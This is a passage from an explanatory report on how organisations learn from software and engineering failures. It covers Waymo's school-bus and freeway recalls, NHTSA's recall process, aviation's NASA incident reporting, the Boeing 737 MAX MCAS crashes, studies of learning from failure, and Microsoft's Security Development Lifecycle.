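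Software habits seem to best explain why both companies exposed the public to faults they had not yet fixed. Bad management better explains why Uber did not supervise its operators and why Cruise's lawyers let incomplete reports go out. Because both companies failed, their cases cannot show how common either problem is among companies that did not. A second person in the car, a working emergency brake and a safety department with the authority to stop testing would help whether the cause was software habits or bad management.

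## Do software recalls stop self-driving cars from repeating a failure?

Software recalls have not reliably stopped self-driving cars from repeating a failure. Waymo recalled its robotaxis for passing stopped school buses, and later for driving into freeway construction zones. Both problems came back after the company updated every affected car. A recall can now deliver a patch within days, but the company does not have to prove to NHTSA that the patch works before its cars keep driving.

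### How a recall works when the defect is in software

In the United States, no agency approves a car before it goes on sale. Manufacturers certify that their vehicles meet federal safety standards, which cover equipment such as brakes and airbags but not whether driving software obeys traffic law. Koopman, who has worked on self-driving car safety for about 30 years, suggests in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* adding standards for how automated cars behave at school buses, red lights and rail crossings, with a basic road test. Without such standards, NHTSA mostly acts after sale, when it finds a defect that puts people at unreasonable risk.

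A company that recalls its cars files a report on the defect, the events that led to the recall and the remedy. It must then repair the cars free of charge and send NHTSA eight quarterly progress reports and three annual ones, as the agency reminded Waymo in *Software May Allow Vehicle to Enter and Drive In Freeway Construction Zones* (2026). These progress reports mainly cover how many vehicles have been repaired. Getting every vehicle repaired was the hard part when owners had to visit a repair shop, but Waymo owns its cars and can update them all itself. To find out whether a remedy works, NHTSA has to open a separate investigation, called a recall query.

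NHTSA also depends on hearing about failures. Its 2021 reporting order covers only crashes, so a company does not have to report a car that illegally passes a school bus and hits nobody.

Autopilot, Tesla's driver-assistance system, steers and controls the car's speed, but the driver must keep watching the road. NHTSA, the US auto safety regulator, found at least 13 fatal crashes in which drivers' foreseeable misuse of the system seemed to play a part. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars and sent them an update with more prominent warnings and stricter checks on drivers' attention. NHTSA later opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall was adequate.

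NHTSA opened its query in April 2024. By then it knew of 20 crashes in updated cars, and its own early tests of the update had raised concerns. Drivers also had to turn on part of the remedy and could easily turn it off. The crashes do not prove that the update failed, because some would happen among two million cars even if it had helped. But an optional safeguard offers little protection against drivers who already misuse the system. The query was still open in late 2025.

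### Waymo and the school buses

Drivers must stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights or extending its stop arm, because children may be crossing the road. Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces its cars' failures to obey this rule to a software release of August 20, 2025, which most of the cars received in mid-September. Waymo had already programmed its cars not to block buses and other priority vehicles. The new release changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in its way, and drove on. Updates also introduced the faults behind most of the medical software recalls that the FDA studied in the 1990s.

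Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on September 22. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after a Waymo car passed a stopped school bus in Atlanta. Waymo's cars were then driving about two million miles a week, and NHTSA thought it very likely that there had been other cases. Many had occurred in Austin, Texas, where the school district had cameras on all 519 of its buses.

On October 30, a Waymo safety committee approved an emergency patch, which the company installed in stages between November 5 and November 17. Waymo told Austin ISD on November 5 that updates were in place. By November 20, the district had counted five more violations, for a total of 19 since the school year began. In *Continuing Violations of Texas Transportation Code § 545.066 and Austin City Code* (2025), the district's lawyers described a car that drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed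 in front of the car was still in the road.

The staged rollout may explain some of those five violations, since the last cars to get the patch ran the old software for 12 days after Waymo reassured the district. Staging is sensible when a patch might make things worse, but here the old version was endangering children.

The district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it could guarantee they would obey the law. In *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, an email from NHTSA, Topka (2025) asked Waymo whether it had complied or planned to. Waymo declined the district's request. It believed the update had made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*. It filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on December 10, more than three weeks after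 it finished installing the remedy.

The violations continued. School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reports that in early December the district lent Waymo a parking lot and seven buses for a four-hour test with two of its cars. The district's transportation director said Waymo's cars then committed two or three more violations. By mid-January the total had reached 24.

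Allowing for holidays, the five violations after November 20 amount to about one per school week, compared with 1.5 before. These numbers are too small to tell whether the patch helped. Four hours in a parking lot could not have settled the question either, because a fleet that commits one or two violations a week in a whole city will very rarely commit one in an afternoon.

### The remote worker's answer

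On the morning of January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a school bus picking up students. According to NTSB's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No," although the bus's red lights were flashing and its stop arms were out. The car then drove past. Five human drivers also passed the stopped bus, and nobody was hurt.

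Waymo had patched the fault described in the recall report, the software's tendency to drive on to get out of a bus's way, but this time the remote worker's mistake led to the same violation. As with the Therac-25, the company had repaired the fault it found, but the hazard remained because it had other causes.

In November 2026, NHTSA closed its original investigation and opened recall query RQ26006, covering 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after Waymo said it had updated every car. The agency has not yet concluded that the remedy failed. It will assess whether the remedy was adequate and what caused the later incidents.

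Waymo replied that it had received no school-bus citation since March (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). The company had linked 12 citations to the original fault over about seven weeks in autumn 2025. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the roughly 20 school weeks between the end of March and early November, so chance cannot explain the drop to zero.

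However, a citation requires a camera or a witness, and many school districts have no cameras on their buses, so Waymo's count would miss some violations. Its reply and NHTSA's finding can still both be true if the violations continued through the winter and then became rare. In that case, Waymo solved most of the problem, but it took about four months longer than the company had said.

### Waymo and the freeway construction zones

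Waymo tested its cars on California's freeways for years before it began carrying the public on freeways in November 2025, according to a spokesperson cited in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning* (Paoletto, 2026). The first problems that Waymo describes in its *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) occurred the following April, when its cars drove past ramp closure signs into construction zones in Phoenix six times, including five times on one day. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had given the cars better information about planned closures.

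On May 18, seven Waymo cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between traffic cones into lanes where work was under way. The software had either failed to recognize the construction zone or given too much weight to avoiding other hazards. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day, and in June it recalled 3,871 vehicles. The update improved the software's recognition of construction zones, gave those zones higher priority, and slowed the car when the software detected that it might be in one. Waymo began installing it on June 16 and resumed freeway service on June 25.

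The problem returned in the fall. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports that Waymo counted eight incidents involving closed lanes between October 1 and November 6, and three more on November 9. In one, on November 5, three cars entered a closed section of Route 101 near Burlingame. The next day, California Highway Patrol officers were slowing traffic on Interstate 280 when a Waymo car tried to overtake them on the shoulder, and an officer had to swerve in front of it.

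The California DMV barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways on November 11, calling their freeway driving "an imminent hazard to public safety." It told KQED that the new incidents had followed earlier restrictions and corrective actions (*‘Hazard to Public Safety’*). Waymo then paused freeway rides in every market where it offered them but kept testing with trained specialists behind the wheel, Potter reports in *Waymo Is Banned From California Freeways After A Series Of Incidents*.

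Waymo filed two more recalls on November 19, each covering 4,488 vehicles. One was for cars entering closed freeway lanes, and the company was still working on the remedy at the end of November. The other was for cars not responding properly to police officers directing traffic. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) explains that this second recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions before something briefly hid the officer from view.

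### What the recalls added

Waymo usually updated its software or restricted its service before filing a recall. The earliest of the six examples below, Waymo's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025), covers software that Waymo had begun replacing six months before the recall. In the flooding case, NHTSA accepted tighter weather limits and new maps as an interim remedy.

| Recall filed | What the cars did | What Waymo had done by then |
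|---|---|---|
| May 2025 | Hit gates, chains and similar barriers | Released new software six months earlier |
| December 2025 | Passed stopped school buses | Updated every car three weeks earlier |
| Spring 2026 | Drove into standing water on faster roads | Restricted service in bad weather |
| June 2026 | Entered freeway construction zones | Restricted freeway driving |
| November 2026 | Entered closed freeway lanes | Stopped freeway rides |
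| November 2026 | Did not stay stopped for police directing traffic | Updated the software two weeks earlier |

The recalls therefore repaired little and were valuable mainly because they put the failures on the public record. Waymo had to explain in its December 2025 report that one of its own updates had caused the school-bus fault, and to say when it had finished the remedy. NHTSA based its recall query on a comparison of that date with the dates of later incidents. If Waymo had patched the cars without filing a recall, outsiders would have found it much harder to show that the problem continued after the patch.

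But the process is slow. NHTSA opened the query almost a year after Waymo said it had updated every car, though the agency had been investigating throughout. The California DMV acted faster, restricting Waymo's permit within a week of the incidents on Route 101 and Interstate 280.

The two agencies also differ in whether Waymo has to prove its cars are ready. Waymo decided for itself when its cars could return to the freeway after the June recall, but since the November ban it has to show the DMV that they can reliably handle construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards before they can return in California. The DMV could demand this because Waymo needs a DMV permit to operate there. The DMV also acted in response to near misses, before anyone was hurt.

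The Austin school district could ask Waymo to stop but could not force it to. Koopman notes that a human driver with dozens of school-bus violations would probably have lost their license, while Waymo faced no visible consequence from the state. He proposes a penalty point system for the fleet, which would make sense because the cars all run the same software. Comparing Waymo to one driver is still a little unfair, since the violations came from a whole fleet.

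### How a fleet can be safer and still fail to fix a hazard

Waymo's overall safety record is very good. Its cars have had about 3 serious crashes in 271.3 million miles, while it estimates that human drivers would have had 58 over the same distance. It also claims 82% fewer crashes that cause any injury. These are the company's own comparisons, and they are weaker evidence for freeways, where it has carried the public for only about a year. Even so, its estimate of the human crash rate would have to be far too high for its cars to be as dangerous as ordinary drivers.

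The school-bus failures hardly affect this record. Waymo received 12 citations in seven weeks while driving two million miles a week, or about one every 1.2 million miles, and none of those cases involved a collision. If one violation in 200 had seriously injured a child, the 24 violations in Austin would have added an expected 0.12 serious crashes to Waymo's 3, and the fleet would still have had about 95% fewer serious crashes than human drivers.

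It is less clear whether Waymo's cars were also better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo said they were, but Koopman's rough estimate is that the cars committed perhaps 10 times as many violations as human drivers would have. Neither has published a full calculation. Human drivers also pass school buses illegally, and Austin's cameras record a little over 7,000 such passes a year.

Waymo has a reason not to suspend service, because some of its passengers would instead travel with human drivers, who are more dangerous on average. If the pause that Austin requested had shifted 50,000 miles a week to human drivers, it would have caused about one extra serious crash every two years, by Waymo's figures. In two years, it would also have prevented about 150 school-bus violations, at 1.5 a week. The pause would therefore have reduced serious harm only if more than one in 150 of those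 violations would have seriously injured a child.

The real risk is probably much lower than one in 150, because at that rate the human drivers who pass Austin's school buses would seriously injure nearly 50 children a year. On these assumptions, Waymo was right to refuse a complete pause.

But Waymo had other choices. Koopman points out that it could have put safety drivers in the cars, or used the apps that track school buses to keep its cars away from them. Either measure would have kept most of the safety benefit while reducing the danger to children. A good average safety record can justify keeping the cars on the road, but not leaving a known hazard in place when the company could reduce it cheaply.

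The case for stopping freeway rides was stronger. Waymo's cars kept carrying passengers on ordinary streets, so the pause gave up less of the safety benefit. The danger was also greater, since a car entering a construction zone at freeway speed may encounter workers on foot.

An average can also hide how quickly risk changes. Cars that run the same software tend to make the same mistake, so seven of them could drive into closed lanes in one day. Waymo's cars had driven more than 100 million miles by July 2025, but data from those miles could not reflect a fault the company introduced in August.

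In October 2026, reports said that Waymo planned to expand to 20,000 cars, more than six times as many as it recalled over the school buses. If the same fault appeared in a fleet that size, the company could expect about 11 citations a week instead of fewer than two. To keep total violations the same, it would have to find a working patch in less than a sixth of the time.

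## What do aviation and studies of other industries show about learning from failure?

Airlines learn from accidents and from near misses that look dangerous, but they seem to learn little from near misses that look harmless. US aviation has a system for people to report their own mistakes before anyone is harmed, whereas NHTSA's order on self-driving cars covers only crashes. The reporting system probably makes flying safer, though nobody has cleanly separated its effect from that of better equipment. Learning also does no good unless someone acts on it. After a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in October 2018, the US aviation regulator calculated that the plane's software would cause more crashes, yet it let 737 MAXs keep flying while Boeing prepared a patch. A second 737 MAX crashed less than five months after the first.

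### Three agencies with separate jobs

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) writes safety rules, approves aircraft designs, licenses pilots and directs more than 45,000 flights a day (GAO, 2025). It can fine an airline, suspend a pilot's license or ground a type of aircraft.

The NTSB, which investigated the Uber crash, also investigates aircraft accidents. It can demand documents and testimony, and it draws on experts from the manufacturer, the airline and the FAA. Its reports name a probable cause and often make recommendations, which the FAA has to answer but does not have to follow. Congress made the board fully independent in the 1970s so that it could criticize the FAA, whose rules or controllers may have contributed to a crash. The board does not write or enforce the rules, so it does not have to defend its own decisions about them.

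NASA, which has no power over pilots or airlines, collects reports of near misses through the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). The system grew out of a crash in December 1974, when a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia and killed all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the same mountain, but United had no way to share the warning with other airlines.

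The FAA started an incident reporting program in April 1975. Pilots had reason not to report their mistakes to the agency that could suspend them, and that August the FAA arranged for NASA to receive the reports instead. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026), a paper on AI governance, argues that without such separation, operators tend to suppress incident reports or regulators tend to politicize them.

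### One report, from the cockpit to the database

Suppose a pilot mishears an instruction, descends 1,000 feet too low and passes close to another airliner. The FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) explains what happens next:

1. The pilot sends NASA an account, on paper or online. A strip on the form carries the pilot's name and contact details.
2. NASA checks whether the account describes a crime or an accident. If so, it passes the report on with the name attached. Crimes go to the Justice Department and the FAA, and accidents go to the NTSB and the FAA.
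3. If the account reveals an urgent hazard, NASA removes the names and alerts the FAA and others promptly.
4. NASA's staff may contact the pilot with questions. According to NASA, they are retired controllers and mechanics, and active and retired pilots.
5. NASA stamps the strip with the time and returns it to the pilot as a receipt, keeping no copy. It also deletes anything else that could identify the people involved.
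6. The anonymous account may enter a public database, though the FAA's *Business Rules* put the share of reports that do so at less than 20%.

The FAA never learns who wrote the report. But a controller may have seen the descent on radar, and the FAA can act on that. The pilot can then produce the stamped strip. The FAA may still record a violation, but it will not fine the pilot or suspend the pilot's license if four conditions hold:

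- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime, no accident and no sign that the pilot was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the pilot in violation during the previous five years.
- The pilot can prove that the report went to NASA within 10 days of the violation, or within 10 days of when the pilot learned of it or should have.

This bargain is clever because the pilot gains something by reporting even though the FAA never sees the pilot's name. The exceptions limit the benefit to honest mistakes that ended well. When the FAA moved to narrow the immunity in 1979, opponents told Congress that the change would cut off the reports, but pilots kept reporting.

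Hospitals that used the Therac-25 had no neutral body like this to which they could report its frequent malfunctions.

### Did reporting make flying safer?

The FAA's *Aviation Voluntary Reporting Programs* (2021) credits voluntary reports with having "significantly contributed" to the airlines' safety record. The FAA helps run these programs, so its assessment is not independent. The accident rate fell by about 65% between 2005 and 2025, from one per 268,703 flights to one per 760,000, according to Searle's *The Safety Paradox* (2026), written for the airline association IATA.

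However, ASRS was almost 30 years old by 2005, and many other things changed before and after that date. The TWA crash that led to ASRS also led the FAA to require alarms that directly prevent such accidents by warning pilots when they are about to hit the ground. Later airliners also had collision-avoidance systems and more reliable engines, and crews trained in better simulators.

The airlines also added other sources of information. In Aviation Safety Action Programs, employees report problems to a group that includes the airline, the FAA and usually a labor union, and the group responds with corrective action instead of punishment. Airlines also analyze digital data from ordinary flights, which can reveal a risky landing that no pilot thought worth reporting. A simple comparison of accident rates before and after these changes cannot separate their effects.

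The number of safety reports can't show whether flying has become more dangerous, because a rise may also mean that more people trust the reporting system. Pierobon (2026) argues in *Trusting the Process* that reporting works only if staff believe it will bring a meaningful response.

Comparing each airline with itself over time gives better evidence. *Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near-Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) used the records of 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The method allowed for lasting differences between airlines, so an airline that was always careful could not be mistaken for one that had learned. Airlines improved after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents, so one crash can make a whole industry safer if other airlines hear about it.

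Airlines also improved after near misses with obvious danger, but not after those without clear warning signs. Georgetown University's *U.S. Airlines Learning from Accident Close Calls, But They Can Try Harder* explains that a near miss had to belong to a recognized category that people knew had caused accidents before. Otherwise, people took a safe landing as proof that the system worked.

The study's example is Southwest Flight 1455. In March 2000, the plane crashed through a metal fence at the end of a short runway in Burbank, California, crossed a street and stopped near a gas station. The pilots had made a steep, fast approach known as a "slam dunk". Such approaches had worked before, and each success made them seem more normal.

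Even a complete record of near misses can be hard to interpret. Four airports with equipment that tracks aircraft on the ground recorded these close calls in one month:

| Airport | Aircraft interactions | Within 3 seconds of a possible collision | Rate per 100,000 interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlanta | 253,360 | 21 | 8 |
| New York JFK | 148,883 | 8 | 5 |
| Minneapolis–St. Paul | 64,607 | 6 | 9 |
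| Memphis | 16,433 | 5 | 30 |

None of the airports had a taxiway collision between aircraft. Atlanta had the most close calls but an ordinary rate, while Memphis had the highest rate but only five cases. Madsen and colleagues point out that frequent close calls might mean an airport is heading for a collision, or that its controllers are good at handling aircraft close together. Somebody has to investigate to find out which, and there are many errors to investigate. Madsen says in a release carried by Newswise that potentially hazardous errors occur on 68% of commercial flights and that very few lead to an accident.

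### How MCAS reached passengers

The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Its engines were larger than those of earlier 737s and sat farther forward, which tended to push the nose up in some steep maneuvers. To counter this, Boeing added software called the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), which moved part of the tail to push the nose down when a sensor showed it pointing too high.

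The aircraft had two of these sensors, but MCAS relied on only one at a time. If that sensor failed, MCAS could push the nose down during a normal climb. Pilots could counter this movement with a switch, but MCAS would push the nose down again a few seconds later.

Boeing left MCAS out of the pilots' manual. It expected pilots who had never heard of the system to treat its effects as a familiar fault and switch off the motor that moved the tail, as Plane & Pilot's *House Transportation Committee Slams Boeing And FAA In 737 Max Debacle* reports. Boeing had reason to doubt that they would, because one of its own test pilots had needed more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and found the result "catastrophic", according to the House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee.

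Boeing also did much of the checking. Under delegated certification, the FAA authorizes a company's employees to do part of the agency's approval work because it lacks the staff to examine every component. The company pays these employees while they judge its design on the government's behalf. Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020) relays the committee's finding that FAA managers overruled the agency's own experts "at the behest of Boeing."

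### Five months between crashes

On October 28, 2018, a faulty sensor set off MCAS on a Lion Air flight in Indonesia. An off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew switch off the tail motor, and they landed safely. Their maintenance report did not mention that they had needed to switch off the motor. The next day a different crew took off in the same aircraft with the same fault. It crashed after 13 minutes, killing all 189 people on board.

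Nine days after the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to remind pilots how to switch off the motor. The order did not name MCAS. Boeing then described the system to airlines and began changing the software. The FAA expected to require the patch by April 2019.

In December, an FAA analysis projected about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life if the software stayed as it was. The analysis assumed that 99 crews in 100 would respond correctly to the fault.

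A rough calculation suggests why the FAA might still have thought it could wait. If 5,000 aircraft each flew for 30 years, 15 crashes would mean one every 10,000 aircraft-years. Fewer than 400 were in service, and in five months they would fly about 150 aircraft-years. On these assumptions, the chance of another crash before the patch was about 1.5%.

But the fleet had already had one crash in less than 18 months of service and at most a few hundred aircraft-years of flying. The 1.5% figure could be right only if the reminder to pilots made the aircraft many times safer, and nobody had shown that it would.

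On March 10, 2019, an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX crashed six minutes after takeoff, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had followed the reminder and switched off the tail motor, but the aircraft was flying too fast for them to move the tail by hand. When they switched the motor back on, MCAS pushed the nose down again. This crash and an earlier one killed 346 people in total (JURIST, *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe*, 2020).

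The FAA grounded the aircraft three days later, after regulators in many other countries had done so. It stayed grounded in the United States for 20 months. The revised MCAS compares both sensors and does not repeatedly push the nose down.

The House committee's Democratic majority investigated for 18 months and concluded that Boeing and the FAA had "gambled with the public's safety" after the first crash, Good Morning America reported. The phrase is harsh but fair, because Boeing and the FAA knew about the danger and which software to change before the second crash. Grounding the fleet of fewer than 400 aircraft would have been very expensive for Boeing and the airlines, but most passengers could have flown on other planes.

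Having separate agencies made no difference here. An investigator can recommend grounding an aircraft, and a reporting system can collect warnings about it, but only a regulator can ground it.

### The 2020 reform and its record so far

In December 2020, Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act, which requires manufacturers to tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's path without a command from the pilot. The FAA can still delegate the approval of critical design features, but it must first examine the assumptions behind them, including how pilots will react. To make delegation harder to abuse, the act also has the FAA approve the employees who do delegated work and penalizes companies that improperly pressure them.

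The next well-known failure was in manufacturing. On January 5, 2024, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight because workers had not refitted the bolts that held it in place. The accident tested the FAA's supervision of Boeing, though it did not directly test the new design rules. The agency responded by sending more inspectors. Its administrator told Congress that it had also taken on issuing the certificates that allow each finished aircraft to fly, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Bicameral Spotlight on Boeing and the FAA*.

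That October, the DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA's Oversight Processes for Identifying and Resolving Boeing Production Issues* (2024) found those processes "not effective". It also found that the FAA still had trouble dealing with allegations of undue pressure inside Boeing's factories, one of the problems Congress had tried to solve with the act nearly four years earlier.

In July 2026, the FAA (2026) allowed Boeing to issue certificates for new aircraft again. The agency said its inspectors would spend more time finding risks earlier in manufacturing. That may be a better use of inspectors than a final check of each aircraft, but the FAA is again relying on Boeing to judge its own work.

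Software repairs can still take years. Bird strikes on two Southwest Airlines flights in 2023 activated a device that protects the 737 MAX's engines, and smoke entered the aircraft. Boeing and the engine maker are working on software that would close a valve automatically when this happens. Hoodline's *Feds rip FAA over 737 MAX engine smoke scare in cockpits* (2026) gives mid-2028 as the target for installing it across the fleet. US airlines were flying about 612 of the aircraft in May 2025. The danger is smaller than with MCAS and pilots know about it, so the case for grounding is much weaker. But the FAA is once again relying on crews to manage a known hazard until a patch is ready.

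Manufacturers design new airliners so rarely that it may be years before anyone can say whether the act prevents another MCAS.

### What rocket launches seem to show

Economists and management researchers have tried to measure learning from failure across whole industries. In a 2010 study, Peter Madsen, who also worked on the airline study, and Vinit Desai examined more than 4,600 rocket launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004. Of those launches, 426 failed, or about one in 11, according to strategy+business' summary of the study, *Making the Most of Failure*. Madsen and Desai estimated how an organization's past successes and failures affected the chance that its next launch would fail.

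Organizations that had experienced failures were less likely to fail later, while past successes brought little improvement. After a year, organizations still had 89% of what they had learned from a failure, but only 34% of what they had learned from a success. At those rates, they would have 70% and 4%, respectively, after three years.

These percentages come from a statistical model, not from tests of what engineers remembered, and the model may be seriously flawed. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* (Bennett and Snyder, 2017) shows that a statistical method can indicate learning where none exists, and lists the rocket study among several that use a similar method.

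Researchers simulated 1,000 attempts at a task, each with a 1% chance of failure regardless of earlier outcomes. They then predicted each outcome from the number of earlier successes and failures. Between failures, the count of past successes rises while the count of past failures stays the same, and each stretch ends in a failure. The calculation therefore links accumulated successes to a higher risk. To keep the overall risk steady, it has to link accumulated failures to a lower one. The result looks like learning from failure, although the simulated outcomes are random.

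Bennett and Snyder then studied 111,719 liver transplants in the United States between 1989 and 2011, counting a death within a day of surgery as a failure. When they applied the usual method to a subset of these records, hospitals appeared to learn from such deaths. But the apparent learning was about twice as large when they replaced the real outcomes with random ones.

A corrected method that used only recent operations found no sign of learning. After one patient died within a day, the next patient's risk was nearly 2%, compared with a normal risk of about 1.2%. The estimate is imprecise, and it does not show that failure makes surgeons worse, because a temporary problem at a hospital could affect two patients in a row. The method covers at most the previous 10 operations, about three months' worth at an average center, so it would miss slower learning.

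Bennett and Snyder stress that they have not refuted the earlier studies, whose details differ, but their simulation makes the rocket result much less convincing. The flaw it shows arises when researchers use past failures to predict more failures of the same kind, so it is less of a problem for the contrast between obvious and harmless-looking near misses at airlines.

Lessons from individual failures can also fade. After a wiring fault destroyed a Delta rocket in 1986, special teams inspected other rockets' wiring, ran tests and developed new tools to protect the wiring. The Space Review recounts that the same type of fault destroyed another rocket twelve years later.

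### Voluntary and mandated car recalls

A company may learn more when it admits a fault itself than when a regulator forces it to. In *The Role of Volition in Organizational Learning*, Haunschild and Rhee (2004) studied every recall by companies that sold passenger cars in the United States from 1966 to 1999. They estimated that a company's voluntary recalls reduced its later mandated recalls more than earlier mandated recalls did, and they attribute this at least partly to shallower learning after mandated recalls. The effect differed between companies that made a wide range of cars and those that specialized.

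This agrees with the idea that pressure makes managers defensive, as it did at Cruise. But a company that recalls cars voluntarily may leave the regulator with fewer recalls to order, even if its cars are no safer. The study of medical device recalls had the same problem. "Voluntary" is also a loose term, since Waymo filed its school-bus recall itself but only after NHTSA had opened an investigation.

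The finding supports rewarding early disclosure, as the FAA does with pilots. Regulators should still keep the power to act when companies don't disclose problems, because companies may recall products voluntarily to avoid being ordered to.

### Learning before the failure

The rocket study examines how organizations learn from failure, and most of the failures it covers destroyed machines, not people. Even so, Desai does not recommend seeking out failure. In the University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010), he advises organizations to study small failures and near misses instead of waiting for large ones.

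The car study comes closer to showing learning before failure, since a company can recall a car before the defect injures anyone, but cars with the defect are already on the road by then. The airline study offers the most direct evidence that organizations can learn from events that hurt nobody, though it also found that they must first see the event as a failure.

Madsen and Desai use the space shuttle as an example. In 2002, a piece of insulation broke off during a launch of Atlantis and damaged a booster. The mission succeeded, and NASA did little to investigate. When insulation struck Columbia a few months later, the damage destroyed the shuttle and killed its seven astronauts. NASA stopped shuttle flights, and investigators reviewed 30,000 documents, conducted more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

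## Has the software industry ever moved from patching to prevention?

Parts of the software industry have moved from patching toward prevention, most clearly in computer security. In 2002, Microsoft stopped nearly all work on a new version of Windows to retrain its developers, and it later issued far fewer serious security bulletins for that version than for its predecessor. Google started writing new Android code in a language that prevents a common kind of flaw. Such flaws fell from 76% of Android's new vulnerabilities in 2019 to under 20% in 2025. Both companies kept patching, and patching has become riskier.

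Security is a fair test of the industry because nobody can undo a theft of data. A company can fix the flaw, but the thieves keep their copies, and while customers can change a stolen password, they can't change their medical history.

### Penetrate and patch

In the 1990s, companies usually looked for security flaws after release. They had a "tiger team" break into the system, then patched whatever holes it had used. In *Testing for security during development*, McGraw (1998) argued for scrapping this approach, known as "penetrate and patch". He wanted developers to analyze security-critical code while they were writing it, using methods that had already worked in software safety.

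METU OpenCourseWare's *Data Protection and Security* lists the usual objections to patching: developers can patch only the flaws they know about, and patches often introduce new problems, fix only the symptom or go uninstalled. Hospitals that used the Therac-25 would have recognized most of these problems. But that machine's faults harmed patients by chance, whereas attackers search for security flaws and tell each other what they find. The chance of harm from a security flaw can therefore jump when the flaw becomes public. *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?* (2026) describes a study by Bilge and Dumitras of 18 flaws that attackers had used before anyone disclosed them. The attacks had gone on for an average of 312 days before disclosure, and their volume then rose by as much as 100,000 times.

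A patch can reveal the flaw it fixes. Suppose a new version of a program differs from the old one only in refusing messages longer than 256 characters. An attacker who compares the two versions learns that a longer message will probably break the old one. This analysis used to take an expert days or weeks, according to *CyberBinGym* (2026), a test of whether AI agents can do the same work. Even critical systems can go unpatched for months or years after a fix comes out, which gives attackers a long time to exploit the flaw.

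Attackers often don't need the patch. In a public dataset used in *Certifying Ghosts* (2026), the median flaw exploited in 2025 was first attacked on or before the day it was disclosed. The dataset leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, which are the great majority. In a study cited in *Exploited Before It Was Fixed?*, only 4% of about 76,000 known flaws had public code for exploiting them. A company can't easily tell in advance which of its own flaws will be in that 4%.

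### Microsoft stops to retrain

In January 2002, Microsoft's chairman, Bill Gates, told employees in a memo to put security first. Microsoft then trained its Windows developers, testers, managers and manual writers in security. Redmond Channel Partner (2003) reported that work on Windows Server 2003 "all but ground to a halt". After the training, the teams reviewed their code for flaws, including old code they had not planned to change.

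Microsoft had started this "security push" when the product was nearly finished. In July 2004 it launched the Security Development Lifecycle, which spreads the same work over a whole project. Lipner and Howard (2005), in *The Trustworthy Computing Security Development Lifecycle*, describe the stages:

1. **Requirements.** The product team gets an adviser from a central security team.
2. **Design.** Developers build a threat model, which lists what an attacker might want, how the attacker could reach it, and what will prevent that. They also switch off features that most users don't need.
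3. **Coding.** Automated tools scan the code for known kinds of mistake, and other tools feed the program malformed data to see whether it fails.
4. **Verification.** The team reviews and tests the nearly finished product.
5. **Release.** The central security team carries out a final review.
6. **Support.** Developers study each flaw that outsiders report and look for others like it.

Microsoft's final review still includes an attempt to break in, but if the review finds a pattern of flaws, the team has to go back to the stage that let them through and correct the cause, such as poor training or a weak tool. Like the FDA's design controls, the review brings in people who did not build the product. Microsoft made the process mandatory for any software that connects to the internet, handles personal information or runs in an organization. It exempted some stand-alone products, such as its *Magic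 School Bus* games for young children.

### Did Microsoft's software become safer?

Microsoft measured its progress by counting security bulletins, the notices it publishes when it patches flaws. The first two rows below are Microsoft's own figures, and the third comes from eWeek's *Microsoft Claims Security Win with New Development Rules*.

| What Microsoft compared | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
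| Serious bulletins in the first 320 days on sale | 40 (Windows 2000 Server) | 9 (Windows Server 2003) |
| Bulletins in the 15 months before and after a major update to SQL Server 2000 | 13 | 3 |
| Bulletins for all products in a year | 72 (2002) | 45 (2004) |

The SQL Server comparison is weak because both periods cover the same product. Researchers find the easy flaws first, so bulletins might have become rarer anyway. The Windows comparison avoids this problem by covering each version for the same length of time after it went on sale. But Microsoft decided what deserved a bulletin, and it rated the older version's bulletins retroactively because it had no formal severity scale when Windows 2000 came out. Another count in eWeek shows a smaller drop, from 62 bulletins to 24.

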